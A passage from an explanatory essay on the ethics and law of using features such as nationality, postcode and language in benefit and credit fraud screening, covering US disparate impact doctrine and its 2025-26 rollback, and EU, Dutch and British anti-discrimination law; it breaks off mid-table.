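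Risse and Zeckhauser would reply that society should remove the causes of such differences, but that officials need not ignore useful indicators in the meantime. This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to prohibit every feature with an unjust history, since an agency has to consider income when it awards a means-tested benefit, even though discrimination affects what people earn. But Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts against an action, so an agency can weigh this objection against the usefulness of the feature. The objection has little weight if the agency only asks for one payslip, but much more if it stops someone's rent money.

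### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a Washington club, where a white woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the Black men in the building had been staff, the statistics would have supported her guess, but she would still seem to have done something wrong.

Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss defend versions of moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong a person. Bolinger argues that someone who treats a racial generalisation as settling the matter may lack adequate justification, given the harm a mistake would do. Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception, and she extends moral encroachment to judgements of probability.

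An obvious reply is that the statistics are equally strong whatever is at stake, and that morality restricts only what people do with them. This dispute matters less for an agency than for a philosopher, because an agency that asks for a document need not believe that the applicant is guilty, so an argument about full belief does not apply to it. In *Suspecting, Blaming, and Profiling*, Lippert-Rasmussen discusses Alexandra Lloyd's related objection that profiling involves suspicion, suspicion involves blame, and blame requires a full and justified belief. An agency that sends a routine request to many people can reasonably deny that it blames any of them.

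Moss's version is harder to avoid, because a risk score is a judgement of probability. But a system that estimates a 2% chance of abuse already allows for a 98% chance that the person is an exception. The agency still has to decide whether 2% is enough to act on.

Suppose catching an abusive application is worth *G*, flagging an honest one does harm *H*, and the probability of abuse is *p*. Apart from the agency's own costs, a flag does more good than harm only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* must exceed *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*). At a 2% chance of abuse, *G* must be more than 49 times *H*. If asking for a document costs an honest applicant €5, catching an abuser must be worth more than €245. If a home visit does €200 of harm, the figure rises to €9,800.

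An agency can therefore need more evidence when the stakes are higher, even if moral encroachment is false. The calculation applies to every feature, including those unrelated to a protected group. But it counts each harm separately, so it leaves out the injustice of repeatedly imposing small harms on the same people. High stakes can also justify more checking, as when paying an identity thief would leave the real claimant without money.

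### When profiling increases abuse

We have so far assumed that the amount of abuse is fixed, but people may change their behaviour when they know whom an agency checks. Risse and Zeckhauser warn that if police investigate only the most likely offenders, everyone else gets a "free crime". Such reactions are central to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's criticism of profiling, and in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006) he asks whether profiling is effective even against terrorism.

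Diggit Magazine retells one of his examples, in which 8% of a minority of 200,000 people offend, compared with 6% of the majority. If police make 10,000 searches at random, the minority makes up 25% of the people they imprison. If they make the same number of searches but direct more of them at the minority, its share rises to 47%, although neither group's offending rate has changed.

Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase total offending if checks deter the profiled group less than they deter the other group. Suppose a benefit office has 20,000 minority claimants and 80,000 majority claimants, with abuse rates of 8% and 6% respectively. It makes 10,000 checks at random and then moves 2,000 of them from the majority to the minority. The table shows the result under three assumptions about how many people each extra check deters. Each check the office removes leads the same number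 of people to start cheating.

| Policy and people deterred per extra check | Minority abusers | Majority abusers | All abusers | Abusers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 1,600 | 4,800 | 6,400 | 640 |
| Profiling; minority 0.1, majority 0.4 | 1,400 | 5,600 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Profiling; 0.2 in both groups | 1,200 | 5,200 | 6,400 | 630 |
| Profiling; minority 0.4, majority 0.1 | 800 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 535 |

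The change in total abuse equals the number of checks moved times the amount by which the majority's response exceeds the minority's. In the second row, there are 600 more abusers than before and the office catches 60 more, so managers might think that profiling is working. In the last row, the office catches fewer people because profiling has deterred more people from abuse. An agency that judges its profile by the number of abusers caught could therefore keep a harmful profile and drop a useful one.

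The example assumes that the number of checks stays the same, that people know who is more likely to face one, and that each group's response is steady. The difference in abuse rates doesn't show which group responds more. Harcourt's profiled group might respond less because its members have fewer legal ways to earn money. Risse and Zeckhauser suggest a reason to expect a profiled group to respond more. If young men offend mainly because their friends do, enough extra enforcement might persuade a whole group of friends to stop.

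If an agency keeps its profile secret, most people cannot react to it, so it deters less and is less likely to backfire. Professional fraudsters may still discover the profile by trying different applications, then choose stolen identities that it won't flag. This matters even if the check is very short, because fraudsters care about getting caught, not about how long an honest person waits. The argument also applies to morally innocent features, such as self-employment. It is a reason to measure deterrence before claiming that a profile reduces fraud, but it does not show that using any particular feature is unjust.

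### Nationality, postcode, language and mismatched documents

An agency can choose its features without deciding which philosopher is right. The arguments raise five considerations: whether people control the feature, whether it has a causal link to the abuse, where the correlation comes from, who bears the burden, and what message using the feature sends. The table applies these considerations to four features that a benefit office might use, assuming that each predicts abuse.

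| | Nationality | Postcode | Language of the application | Mismatch between documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Very little | Limited by income and housing | Some, but learning takes years | Some, though offices also make mistakes |
| Causal link to abuse | Usually none | Weak, unless the address is in dispute | Usually none | Often direct, since forgery can cause it |
| Likely origin of the correlation | Poverty, unfamiliar rules | Segregation, poverty, local fraud rings | Confusing forms, unfamiliar rules | Forgery, clerical errors, different alphabets |
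| Burden on honest people | Concentrated on foreigners | Concentrated in some neighbourhoods | Concentrated on migrants | More widely spread, but heavier on people whose names vary |
| Message | Foreigners are suspect | Depends on the area's reputation | Non-native speakers are suspect | This file needs explaining |

Nationality is the hardest feature to justify because people can rarely change it, it usually has no causal link to fraud, and the same foreigners may face suspicion from several institutions. Asking for only one document reduces the burden but still signals that foreigners are suspect. A benefit office should therefore not use nationality as a general sign of risk, even for a short check, if it has other evidence to use. When entitlement itself depends on nationality or residence status, however, the office can ask everyone for the same proof.

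Postcode is a less clear case. A cluster of false claims in one area may be evidence of a local fraud ring, and a neighbourhood usually includes people of different origins. But if an area is known as a minority district, checking its residents can insult that minority, as the EU's highest court recognised in the CHEZ case about electricity meters in a Roma district. To find a fraud ring, the office can use more specific evidence, such as 40 unrelated claims that name the same flat or bank account. If that evidence is not enough, postcode might at most help the office decide where to send a simple request for information.

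The language of an application is weak evidence of whether the applicant is honest. If an office offers a form in Turkish and then treats people who use it as riskier, it punishes them for accepting help. Some will switch to the Dutch form and make more mistakes. Poor spelling is also weak evidence, and the office could respond to it by offering an interpreter. But if 30 applications contain the same unusual sentence, copying could have caused the match. Such a match is closer to Thomson's witness than to her taxi statistics, although the office should first check that an advice centre didn't give all 30 applicants the same template.

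A mismatch between documents is the most justifiable feature to use, because a forged payslip or a stolen identity can produce it directly. An applicant can also explain a mismatch, which is impossible with a statistic about their nationality. But the feature is still not neutral, since one office may write a name as Mohammed and another as Muhammad, and many women who changed their name when they married have documents in two surnames. MiDAS even created apparent discrepancies with its own arithmetic. The office should therefore allow for common spelling differences and ask about a mismatch before it stops a payment. If the explanation is satisfactory, the office should record it so that the same name does not cause another flag next year.

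## What United States discrimination law requires

A bank or benefit office may break the law by using a feature it considers morally acceptable. American discrimination law applies to screening mainly through two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without enough justification. In 2025 and 2026 the federal government abandoned much of its disparate impact enforcement but left the ban on disparate treatment in place.

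Suppose a mortgage lender wants to catch applications made in the names of invented people. Adding risk points for every applicant born abroad would be disparate treatment by national origin. The lender could instead flag everyone whose credit file is less than two years old, because an invented person needs a new file. That rule doesn't use national origin, but recent immigrants have new files too. If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants were born abroad, the rule might flag 600 of them (30%) and 400 of the other 8,000 (5%). Whether this is unlawful disparate impact depends on what the lender and its challenger can prove.

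### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements less often, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, can prohibit such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote into Title VII the order in which each side must prove its case, and courts follow similar steps under other laws.

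The challenger begins by identifying a specific practice and showing that it causes the disparity. This is easy in the mortgage example, because a single rule produces both the 30% and the 5%. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a case about where Texas placed tax credits for low-income housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that a statistical disparity is not enough without proof that the defendant's policy caused it. Causation is hard to prove when the model is secret, as the homeowners suing State Farm have found. Title VII lets a challenger treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This provision seems well suited to a language model that reads an entire file, but it covers only employment.

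The lender then has to justify the rule. An employer must show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The former federal rules on credit, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from a consumer advocacy group, required "a legitimate business need". Preventing fraud is plainly such a need, so a lender should rarely lose on that point. It is more likely to lose because it cannot show that the feature helps prevent fraud.

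If 100 of the 10,000 applications are fraudulent and the rule catches 60 of them, its hit rate is 6%, six times the base rate. The lender can defend the rule on that basis. DUO, the Dutch student grant agency, could not have defended its rule about vocational students this way, because an outside test found no statistical support for it. An operator that has audited a random sample is in a much better position to make this defence than one that has only its past investigations.

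Even a justified rule can fail if the challenger shows that there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way to achieve the same aim at similar cost with less burden on the group. For example, the lender might be able to flag new credit files only when the applicant's name also doesn't match the Social Security number.

| | New credit file | New file and failed match |
|---|---|---|
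| Applicants born abroad flagged | 600 (30%) | 120 (6%) |
| Other applicants flagged | 400 (5%) | 160 (2%) |
| Fraudulent applications caught | 60 | 58 |
| Hit rate | 6% | 21% |

The lender would struggle to defend the broader rule against the narrower alternative. If the narrower rule caught only 35 frauds, though, the lender could reasonably answer that the rule doesn't meet its need as well. The narrower rule still flags people born abroad at three times the rate of others, but the lender could probably keep it if nobody found a better one, because disparate impact law does not require equal flag rates.

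Under Title VII, the challenger must also show that the employer refuses to adopt the alternative. A gatekeeper therefore has a stronger case if it has searched for alternatives and recorded why it rejected them.

### Which laws reach which gatekeepers

No single federal law covers all screening. The table gives the position in early December 2026 and leaves out some narrow exceptions.

| Law | Who must obey it | Open use of race or national origin | Neutral feature with an unjustified unequal effect |
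|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders to consumers and businesses | Prohibited | Not covered, according to the federal regulator; courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, mortgage lenders and, according to several courts, home insurers | Prohibited | Covered |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Recipients of federal money, such as state benefit offices and most universities | Prohibited | Not covered by the statute; several departments have removed it from their rules |
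| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employers | Prohibited | Covered |
| Section 1981 | Anyone who makes contracts, including banks and insurers | Race and ancestry covered, but not birthplace alone | Not covered |
| The Constitution | Government | Almost always unlawful | Not covered without intent |

The credit law applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", which should include a fraud check on a loan application. A debit card payment involves no credit, so a customer whose bank blocks a payment because of a foreign name would have to rely on Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, or on state law. The State Farm homeowners are using the Fair Housing Act. State law matters more for car and health insurance.

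Government agencies have the most freedom to use neutral features. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others, but that gap would be unconstitutional only if the agency had intended it. Title VI doesn't protect these taxpayers either, because it applies to organisations that receive federal money, not to federal agencies.

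### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies began with their own regulations.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, reversed this in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under that rule, in force since 21 July, the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

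Its main argument is that the credit law lacks the wording about consequences that the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*, especially the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits.

Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact, and that a Senate committee told courts in a 1976 report that they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the Act bases punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that committee reports cannot override the text, and that the damages clause may only distinguish between degrees of intent.

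The text alone favours the agency, but *Inclusive Communities* also allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB attributes this to related provisions of that Act, which it says have no counterpart in the credit law. A court could accept that distinction or reject it as too fine.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., before the rule took effect, and the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both cases appear to be pending. The rule may not last, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the credit law protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith,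 even if a court later strikes the rule down. This reduces the risk under that law for a lender that uses a neutral feature today, even though the rule's future is uncertain.

The Title VI changes affect benefit offices more directly. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025, followed by the Department of Transportation in June 2026 and the Department of Health and Human Services in July. Transportation's old rule banned "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, wording broad enough to cover a scoring model.

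Even before these changes, individuals could not sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI, because the Supreme Court had ruled out such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). They could only complain to the department that funded the programme and hope that it acted. Each department has its own rules, so a state office funded by several departments has to check each set.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development also proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Without the regulation, *Inclusive Communities* would still allow disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The mortgage lender in the example could therefore lose under that Act for a rule that the CFPB would permit.

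### What state law still requires

Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, according to NCLC, but not all of them cover disparate impact. The doctrine comes from regulations in some states and from court decisions in others. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. Some states also protect more traits than federal law does.

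The CFPB's interpretation of the federal credit statute does not bind state courts when they interpret their own states' laws. For a lender with customers across the country, using one set of features that satisfies the strictest state law will often be simpler than using a different set in each state. One anonymous commenter on the CFPB rule expected banks to keep their fair-lending programmes largely as they are, because states and private parties could still bring disparate impact claims.

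Benefit offices and insurers need their own legal advice, because a state's credit statute may not apply to them. A gatekeeper should find out whether state law covers its activity, which traits the law protects, whether it allows claims based on unequal effects, and who can sue. The answers can differ even between two products from the same company.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of disparate impact doctrine argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when a decision comes from a model. Developers who train a model on past investigations may want only accuracy, leaving no evidence that they meant to harm anyone. The model can still produce something like DUO's rule about vocational students, which burdened a minority and was not shown to find more abuse. If the law prohibited only disparate treatment, a challenge to such a rule would probably fail unless someone had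 chosen the rule for its effect on the minority.

Opponents argue that the threat of liability makes institutions base decisions on race. Executive Order 14281 claims that this threat all but forces them to "engage in racial balancing". The CFPB fears that lenders will avoid policies that would widen access to credit because they cannot tell how those policies will affect each group. Critics of the CFPB's rule answered that the agency gave no examples of this happening. They added that lending to one person doesn't require refusing another, because the number of loans isn't fixed.

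That reply is weaker for fraud screening, where the number of investigations is often fixed. If an office that investigates 1,000 people a year spares some members of one group, it investigates other people instead. If it raised the threshold for that group to even out the figures, it would treat people differently by race, and the opponents' objection would be right. Replacing a crude feature with a better one is different, because the new rule applies to everyone.

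The objection is therefore weak when a feature doesn't predict abuse, since removing it loses nothing useful. It is more serious when a feature predicts well and has no good substitute. Disparate impact law permits such a feature, but a cautious operator may drop it anyway to avoid a lawsuit, and more fraud will get through. Courts can reduce the fear of being sued by taking the operator's justification seriously at the second step, as the Supreme Court instructed in *Inclusive Communities*.

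### Why using national origin openly remains risky

The federal changes do not legalise a score that adds points for national origin. Such a score is disparate treatment, which Title VI and the credit, housing and employment laws all prohibit. The arguments against disparate impact do not justify it either. The executive order rests on the principle that the law should treat people as individuals, and penalising someone for their origin violates that principle.

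A feature's predictive accuracy is not a general defence to a discrimination claim. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held that the employer had violated Title VII, because many individual women would not live longer than the average man. The same reasoning would apply to a lender that used national origin to screen for fraud, even if its data were excellent.

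The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to consider age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system doesn't count age against elderly applicants. The Act has no similar exception for national origin.

The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973) that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national origin discrimination under Title VII, though it can be if the employer uses citizenship to exclude people of a particular origin. A programme may also need to know someone's immigration status to decide whether they are eligible. But a score that rates citizens of some countries as riskier than citizens of others looks much more like national origin discrimination. Courts also usually apply strict scrutiny when a state denies benefits to lawful immigrants, which means the state must have a compelling reason and a rule narrowly tailored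 to it.

### When a proxy counts as disparate treatment

The ban also covers neutral features that a gatekeeper chooses to stand in for national origin. The new Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if a lender designs or applies them to favour or disadvantage people with those characteristics. It is therefore disparate treatment if a manager who cannot use birthplace asks the developers for another feature that identifies the same people, and they choose the language of the application. This is true even if the manager sincerely believes that immigrants commit more fraud.

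A company's knowledge that a feature correlates with a protected trait is usually not enough to prove that it intended to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although legislators knew that nearly all the beneficiaries would be men. The Court asked whether they had adopted the policy because of its effect on women or in spite of it. A lender that keeps postcode because it helps to find fraud, despite its effect on a minority, would probably defeat a disparate treatment claim. It might still lose a disparate impact claim where one is available.

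A learned model makes this distinction harder to apply, because training can give weight to a proxy that nobody chose. In that case, the developers have no discriminatory purpose at first. But if they discover the proxy, learn that removing it would barely reduce accuracy, and keep it, a court might doubt their reasons. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court told judges to look for intent in circumstances such as the history of a decision, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. A written record of why a feature stayed in the model can therefore help either side.

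### The case before the Supreme Court

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (No. 26-12), a case about how challengers can prove discriminatory intent behind a neutral rule. According to the docket, the question is whether they must show an "aggregate disparate impact" on the targeted racial group, relative to its share of the applicants. The case arises under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, not a disparate impact statute, so it will not directly decide whether Regulation B or the Title VI changes are lawful.

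Parents allege in the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the school board changed the admissions criteria for four selective middle schools in Maryland to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. Under the latest criteria, children entered a lottery if they scored in the 85th percentile or above among pupils at similar schools. By the parents' figures, a child from one of the least poor schools needed a score in the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the mathematics and science lottery, while a child from one of the poorest needed a score in the 60th. Asian American children were concentrated in the less poor schools.

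The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of places was still at least as large as their share of applications. The appeals court had said in an earlier case that comparing a group's results with those under the old policy would turn the old results into a quota. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) argues that this approach would permit many kinds of deliberate discrimination. Somin, whose wife represented the plaintiffs in that earlier case, thinks evidence of a racial motive should require the government to justify its policy.

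The same question could arise in fraud screening. Suppose a racial minority makes up 20% of a benefit office's applicants but only 10% of those it flags. Officials who distrust the minority add a postcode rule to flag more of its members, and its share of flags rises to 18%. Under the appeals court's test, a challenge would fail because 18% is still below 20%, even if the officials had written down their motive. That seems wrong, since each person flagged because of the rule was harmed by a decision based on race. If the Supreme Court rejects the test, agencies will find it harder to defend a deliberate proxy by showing that a group's share of flags is below its share of applicants.

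The parents' brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the school board's on 19 January 2027. The Court had not set a date for argument by late November. If it hears the case this term, it will probably rule by early July 2027. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could also affect how courts use disparate impact evidence in employment cases.

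## What European and British discrimination law requires

European and British law requires a benefit office to justify the unequal effect of a neutral feature, under a stricter test than American disparate impact law applies. In the United States, a state benefit office can often use such a feature without justifying its effect. The leading case on the stricter test concerns electricity theft in Bulgaria.

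### Electricity meters on pylons

In 1999 and 2000 the power company CHEZ put the meters of every customer in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, on concrete pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it placed them at 1.70 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to stop people from damaging or tampering with meters and connecting to the grid illegally. Customers who wanted to read their meter could either ask the company to send a vehicle with a lifting platform or pay for a second meter at home.

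Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, suspected that CHEZ was overcharging her. In 2008 she complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission, which eventually found that CHEZ had discriminated against her. CHEZ appealed to a court in Sofia, which asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the Race Equality Directive. The directive prohibits ethnic discrimination in areas such as social security, education and the supply of services, so it covers benefit offices, banks and insurers.

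In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Race Equality Directive protects anyone who suffers from a measure based on ethnic origin, including the complainant, Nikolova, who is not Roma. By the same reasoning, a non-minority resident of a minority district could challenge a fraud score that penalises the district's postcode.

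The court left the Sofia judges to decide whether CHEZ had discriminated directly, meaning that the residents' ethnic origin had determined its decision. It did not matter that some residents were not Roma. Several facts pointed towards direct discrimination. CHEZ used the pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and it had said in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. It had also placed every resident's meter on the pylons, whether or not anyone had tampered with it, which suggested that it regarded everyone in the district as a potential thief.

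Once a complainant establishes facts like these, the company has to prove that its decision had nothing to do with ethnicity. National courts must also make sure a company cannot defeat a claim by refusing to disclose information. This should help people who challenge a secret model, although they still need some initial evidence.

The Sofia court also doubted whether it could compare Roma districts with others, since the pylons affected non-Roma residents of Gizdova mahala but not Roma who lived elsewhere. The Court of Justice answered that all of a distributor's customers in a town are in a comparable situation as regards having a meter they can read. A benefit office would therefore struggle to argue that applicants from a district with more fraud are not comparable with other applicants. It would still have to justify a neutral rule, though the higher fraud rate might help it do so.

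### What the company had to prove

If CHEZ convinced the Sofia court that it chose the districts only because of recorded tampering, the criterion would be neutral on its face. But it affected Roma in much greater proportions, so it would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The Court of Justice added that the disadvantage need not be especially serious.

The court accepted that preventing fraud and keeping the grid safe are legitimate aims. But CHEZ had produced no evidence of tampering, which it called "common knowledge". The court required CHEZ to prove how much tampering had occurred and why a major risk remained so many years later.

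The judges thought the pylons probably prevented tampering. They were less sure that the pylons were necessary, because the Bulgarian commission said other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used other methods. Press reports also described meters that a company can read remotely and that alert it to tampering. If such methods would prevent tampering, CHEZ could not justify the pylons.

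Even if no other measure worked as well, the Sofia court would have to weigh the harm to the residents. Most had done nothing wrong, but they could not easily check their bills and had to live with a measure that the Court of Justice considered offensive and stigmatising. The Court of Justice indicated that the harm seemed disproportionate but left the final assessment to the Sofia court.

The parties reached an agreement before that court ruled. According to *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, an account by the Open Society Justice Initiative, which represented her, the company began installing accessible smart meters for more than 900 households, including hers, in February 2016. The company had found a workable alternative within seven months of the judgment, so the pylons had probably been unnecessary for some time.

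### Aim, suitability, necessity and proportionality

A lawyer can apply the same four steps to a feature in a fraud score. Suppose a benefit office can make 1,000 checks a year, and an ethnic minority makes up 20% of its applicants. The office tests its score with and without postcode and compares both versions with random selection.

| How the office selects applicants | Abusive applications found | Minority share of those checked |
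|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 20% |
| Score without postcode | 144 | 26% |
| Score with postcode | 150 | 45% |

The aim must first be legitimate, and finding abusive applications plainly is. The feature must also be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. The score as a whole easily passes this test, since it finds more than three times as many abusive applications as random checks, but postcode contributes only six of them. The office would probably fail the necessity test, because without postcode it could still find 96% as many cases with a much smaller burden on the minority.

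If the score without postcode found only 90 abusive applications, the office could argue that it had no adequate alternative. It would still have to show proportionality, meaning that the benefit of finding 60 more abusive applications a year outweighs the harm of checking 190 more minority applicants. It might be able to show this if a check means looking up an address in a register, but that would be much harder if inspectors visit people's homes.

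American disparate impact law usually has no such final step. European law also requires the operator to prove necessity, instead of leaving the challenger to find a better alternative.

These steps cannot make direct ethnic discrimination lawful. The directive's only exceptions are for genuine job requirements and measures to compensate for disadvantage, and neither applies to fraud screening.

The Court of Justice has since interpreted ethnic origin narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia. The lender did this with everyone whose licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, citing its duties to prevent money laundering. The court found no ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth does not by itself determine someone's ethnic origin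 and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group. This seems odd, since it makes a rule legally safer when it burdens many minorities at once.

### Very weighty reasons

The Race Equality Directive does not cover nationality, but the European Convention on Human Rights does. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, applies the convention in 46 countries, including Britain. *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996) concerned a Turkish man who had worked and paid unemployment contributions in Austria. Austria refused him emergency assistance because he was not Austrian. The court ruled that only "very weighty reasons" could justify a difference in treatment based exclusively on nationality, and that Austria had none.

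States can sometimes meet this test. In *Savickis v. Latvia* (2022), the court allowed Latvia to count work done elsewhere in the USSR towards the pensions of citizens but not of permanent residents without citizenship. But in *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), which concerned a Chechen man whom police had turned back at a checkpoint, the court held that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin.

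The court has also ruled on checks that officials deny basing on race. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), police said they had stopped a Black man because he behaved suspiciously. Reports had already described racial profiling by Swiss police as a structural problem, and the police lacked adequate training and procedures to prevent it. Partly for these reasons, the state had to prove that his skin colour had played no role, and it could not. A benefit office that ignores warnings about how it selects people for checks may likewise find it harder to defend itself.

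None of these judgments settles whether an accurate prediction can be a very weighty reason. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which ruled on ING's name searches, answers the question clearly in its risk profiling framework, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025).

### The Dutch framework for risk profiling

The framework covers public agencies and companies that select people for checks using general criteria, without specific information about an offence. It prohibits using race as a criterion in any such profile, regardless of how good the statistics are or what other criteria the profile contains. Race here includes ethnicity, skin colour and migration background.

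An operator can use nationality only if citizenship itself is relevant to the breach it is looking for. The institute's examples are enforcing international sanctions and detecting a tax offence that mainly people with several passports can commit. A correlation between nationality and fraud is not enough. Denmark's Model Abroad would probably fail this test because citizenship does not determine whether someone has moved away. The official who defended its use of citizenship relied on what foreign pensioners tend to do.

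The framework also lists likely proxies, including postcode, language skills, low income, vocational education, household composition and a recently issued citizen service number. An operator may use one only if it passes the four steps above. With this list, DUO would have known that its education criterion was a likely proxy before it checked any students.

On suitability, the institute expects an operator to test a profile without imposing penalties and to measure separately how much each criterion adds. Its necessity test is demanding, because an alternative with less effect on ethnic groups counts as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or finds slightly fewer violations. Proportionality depends on factors such as how intrusive the check is, how much stigma it creates and how serious the violation is. The institute regards preventing a terrorist attack as much more urgent than finding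 benefit fraud. It expects few profiles with a substantial unequal effect on ethnic groups to pass.

The institute also considers it impossible to justify the unequal effects of a self-learning model if the operator cannot explain how the model selects people. That seems slightly too strong, because the operator could still remove an input and test what changes, although this is harder with a language model that has no list of features.

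The framework is guidance, so a Dutch court could disagree with it. In places it goes beyond what EU law requires. For instance, the institute does not follow the part of *Jyske Finans* that requires a challenger to identify a particular disadvantaged group, so a Dutch operator that copied the Danish lender's rule could lose a case before the institute.

### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies to public functions and private services in England, Wales and Scotland. Its definition of race includes nationality, which makes the Act stricter than the EU directive. A benefit office that adds risk points for foreign citizenship discriminates directly and cannot defend itself by showing that the feature is accurate or proportionate. The Act makes exceptions for nationality rules that legislation requires, and for immigration decisions where a minister has authorised different treatment.

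The law treats age differently by allowing an operator to justify direct discrimination if it is proportionate. A British agency could therefore try to defend a model that penalised young people, as Rotterdam's did, but it would need better evidence than a sample of 52 people under 27.

In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague Airport began questioning passengers to stop people from travelling to Britain to claim asylum. They questioned Roma for longer and more sceptically because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. In *European Roma Rights Centre* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was direct discrimination even if the suspicion was reasonable, because the law required officers to treat each passenger as an individual. The court applied an earlier statute, but the principle is the same under the Equality Act.

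Indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 works much as it does in EU law. Since January 2024, the Act has also let people outside a protected group bring a claim if they suffer substantially the same disadvantage as its members. This change preserves the CHEZ rule after Brexit.

Someone challenging a practice does not have to know why it has an unequal effect. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), older candidates and those from ethnic minorities were less likely to pass a civil service test, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that proof of the disparity was enough to require a justification. This helps people challenge complicated models, whose developers may not know which combination of inputs produces the disparity.

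Public bodies also have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had proved that it was biased. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse for failing to check.

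The duty applies to DWP's fraud models but not to an ordinary bank. It regulates how a public body makes a decision, so an agency that has properly studied a feature's effects can still choose to use it, though it could then lose a separate claim for indirect discrimination.

### The AI Act's split between benefits and finance

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), these include a system that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some for a public authority to investigate. The system remains high-risk even if a human takes over after the flag, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

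The Act also classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission gives the example of a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered bank statements. The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, although a lender may still use the result when assessing credit.

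| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
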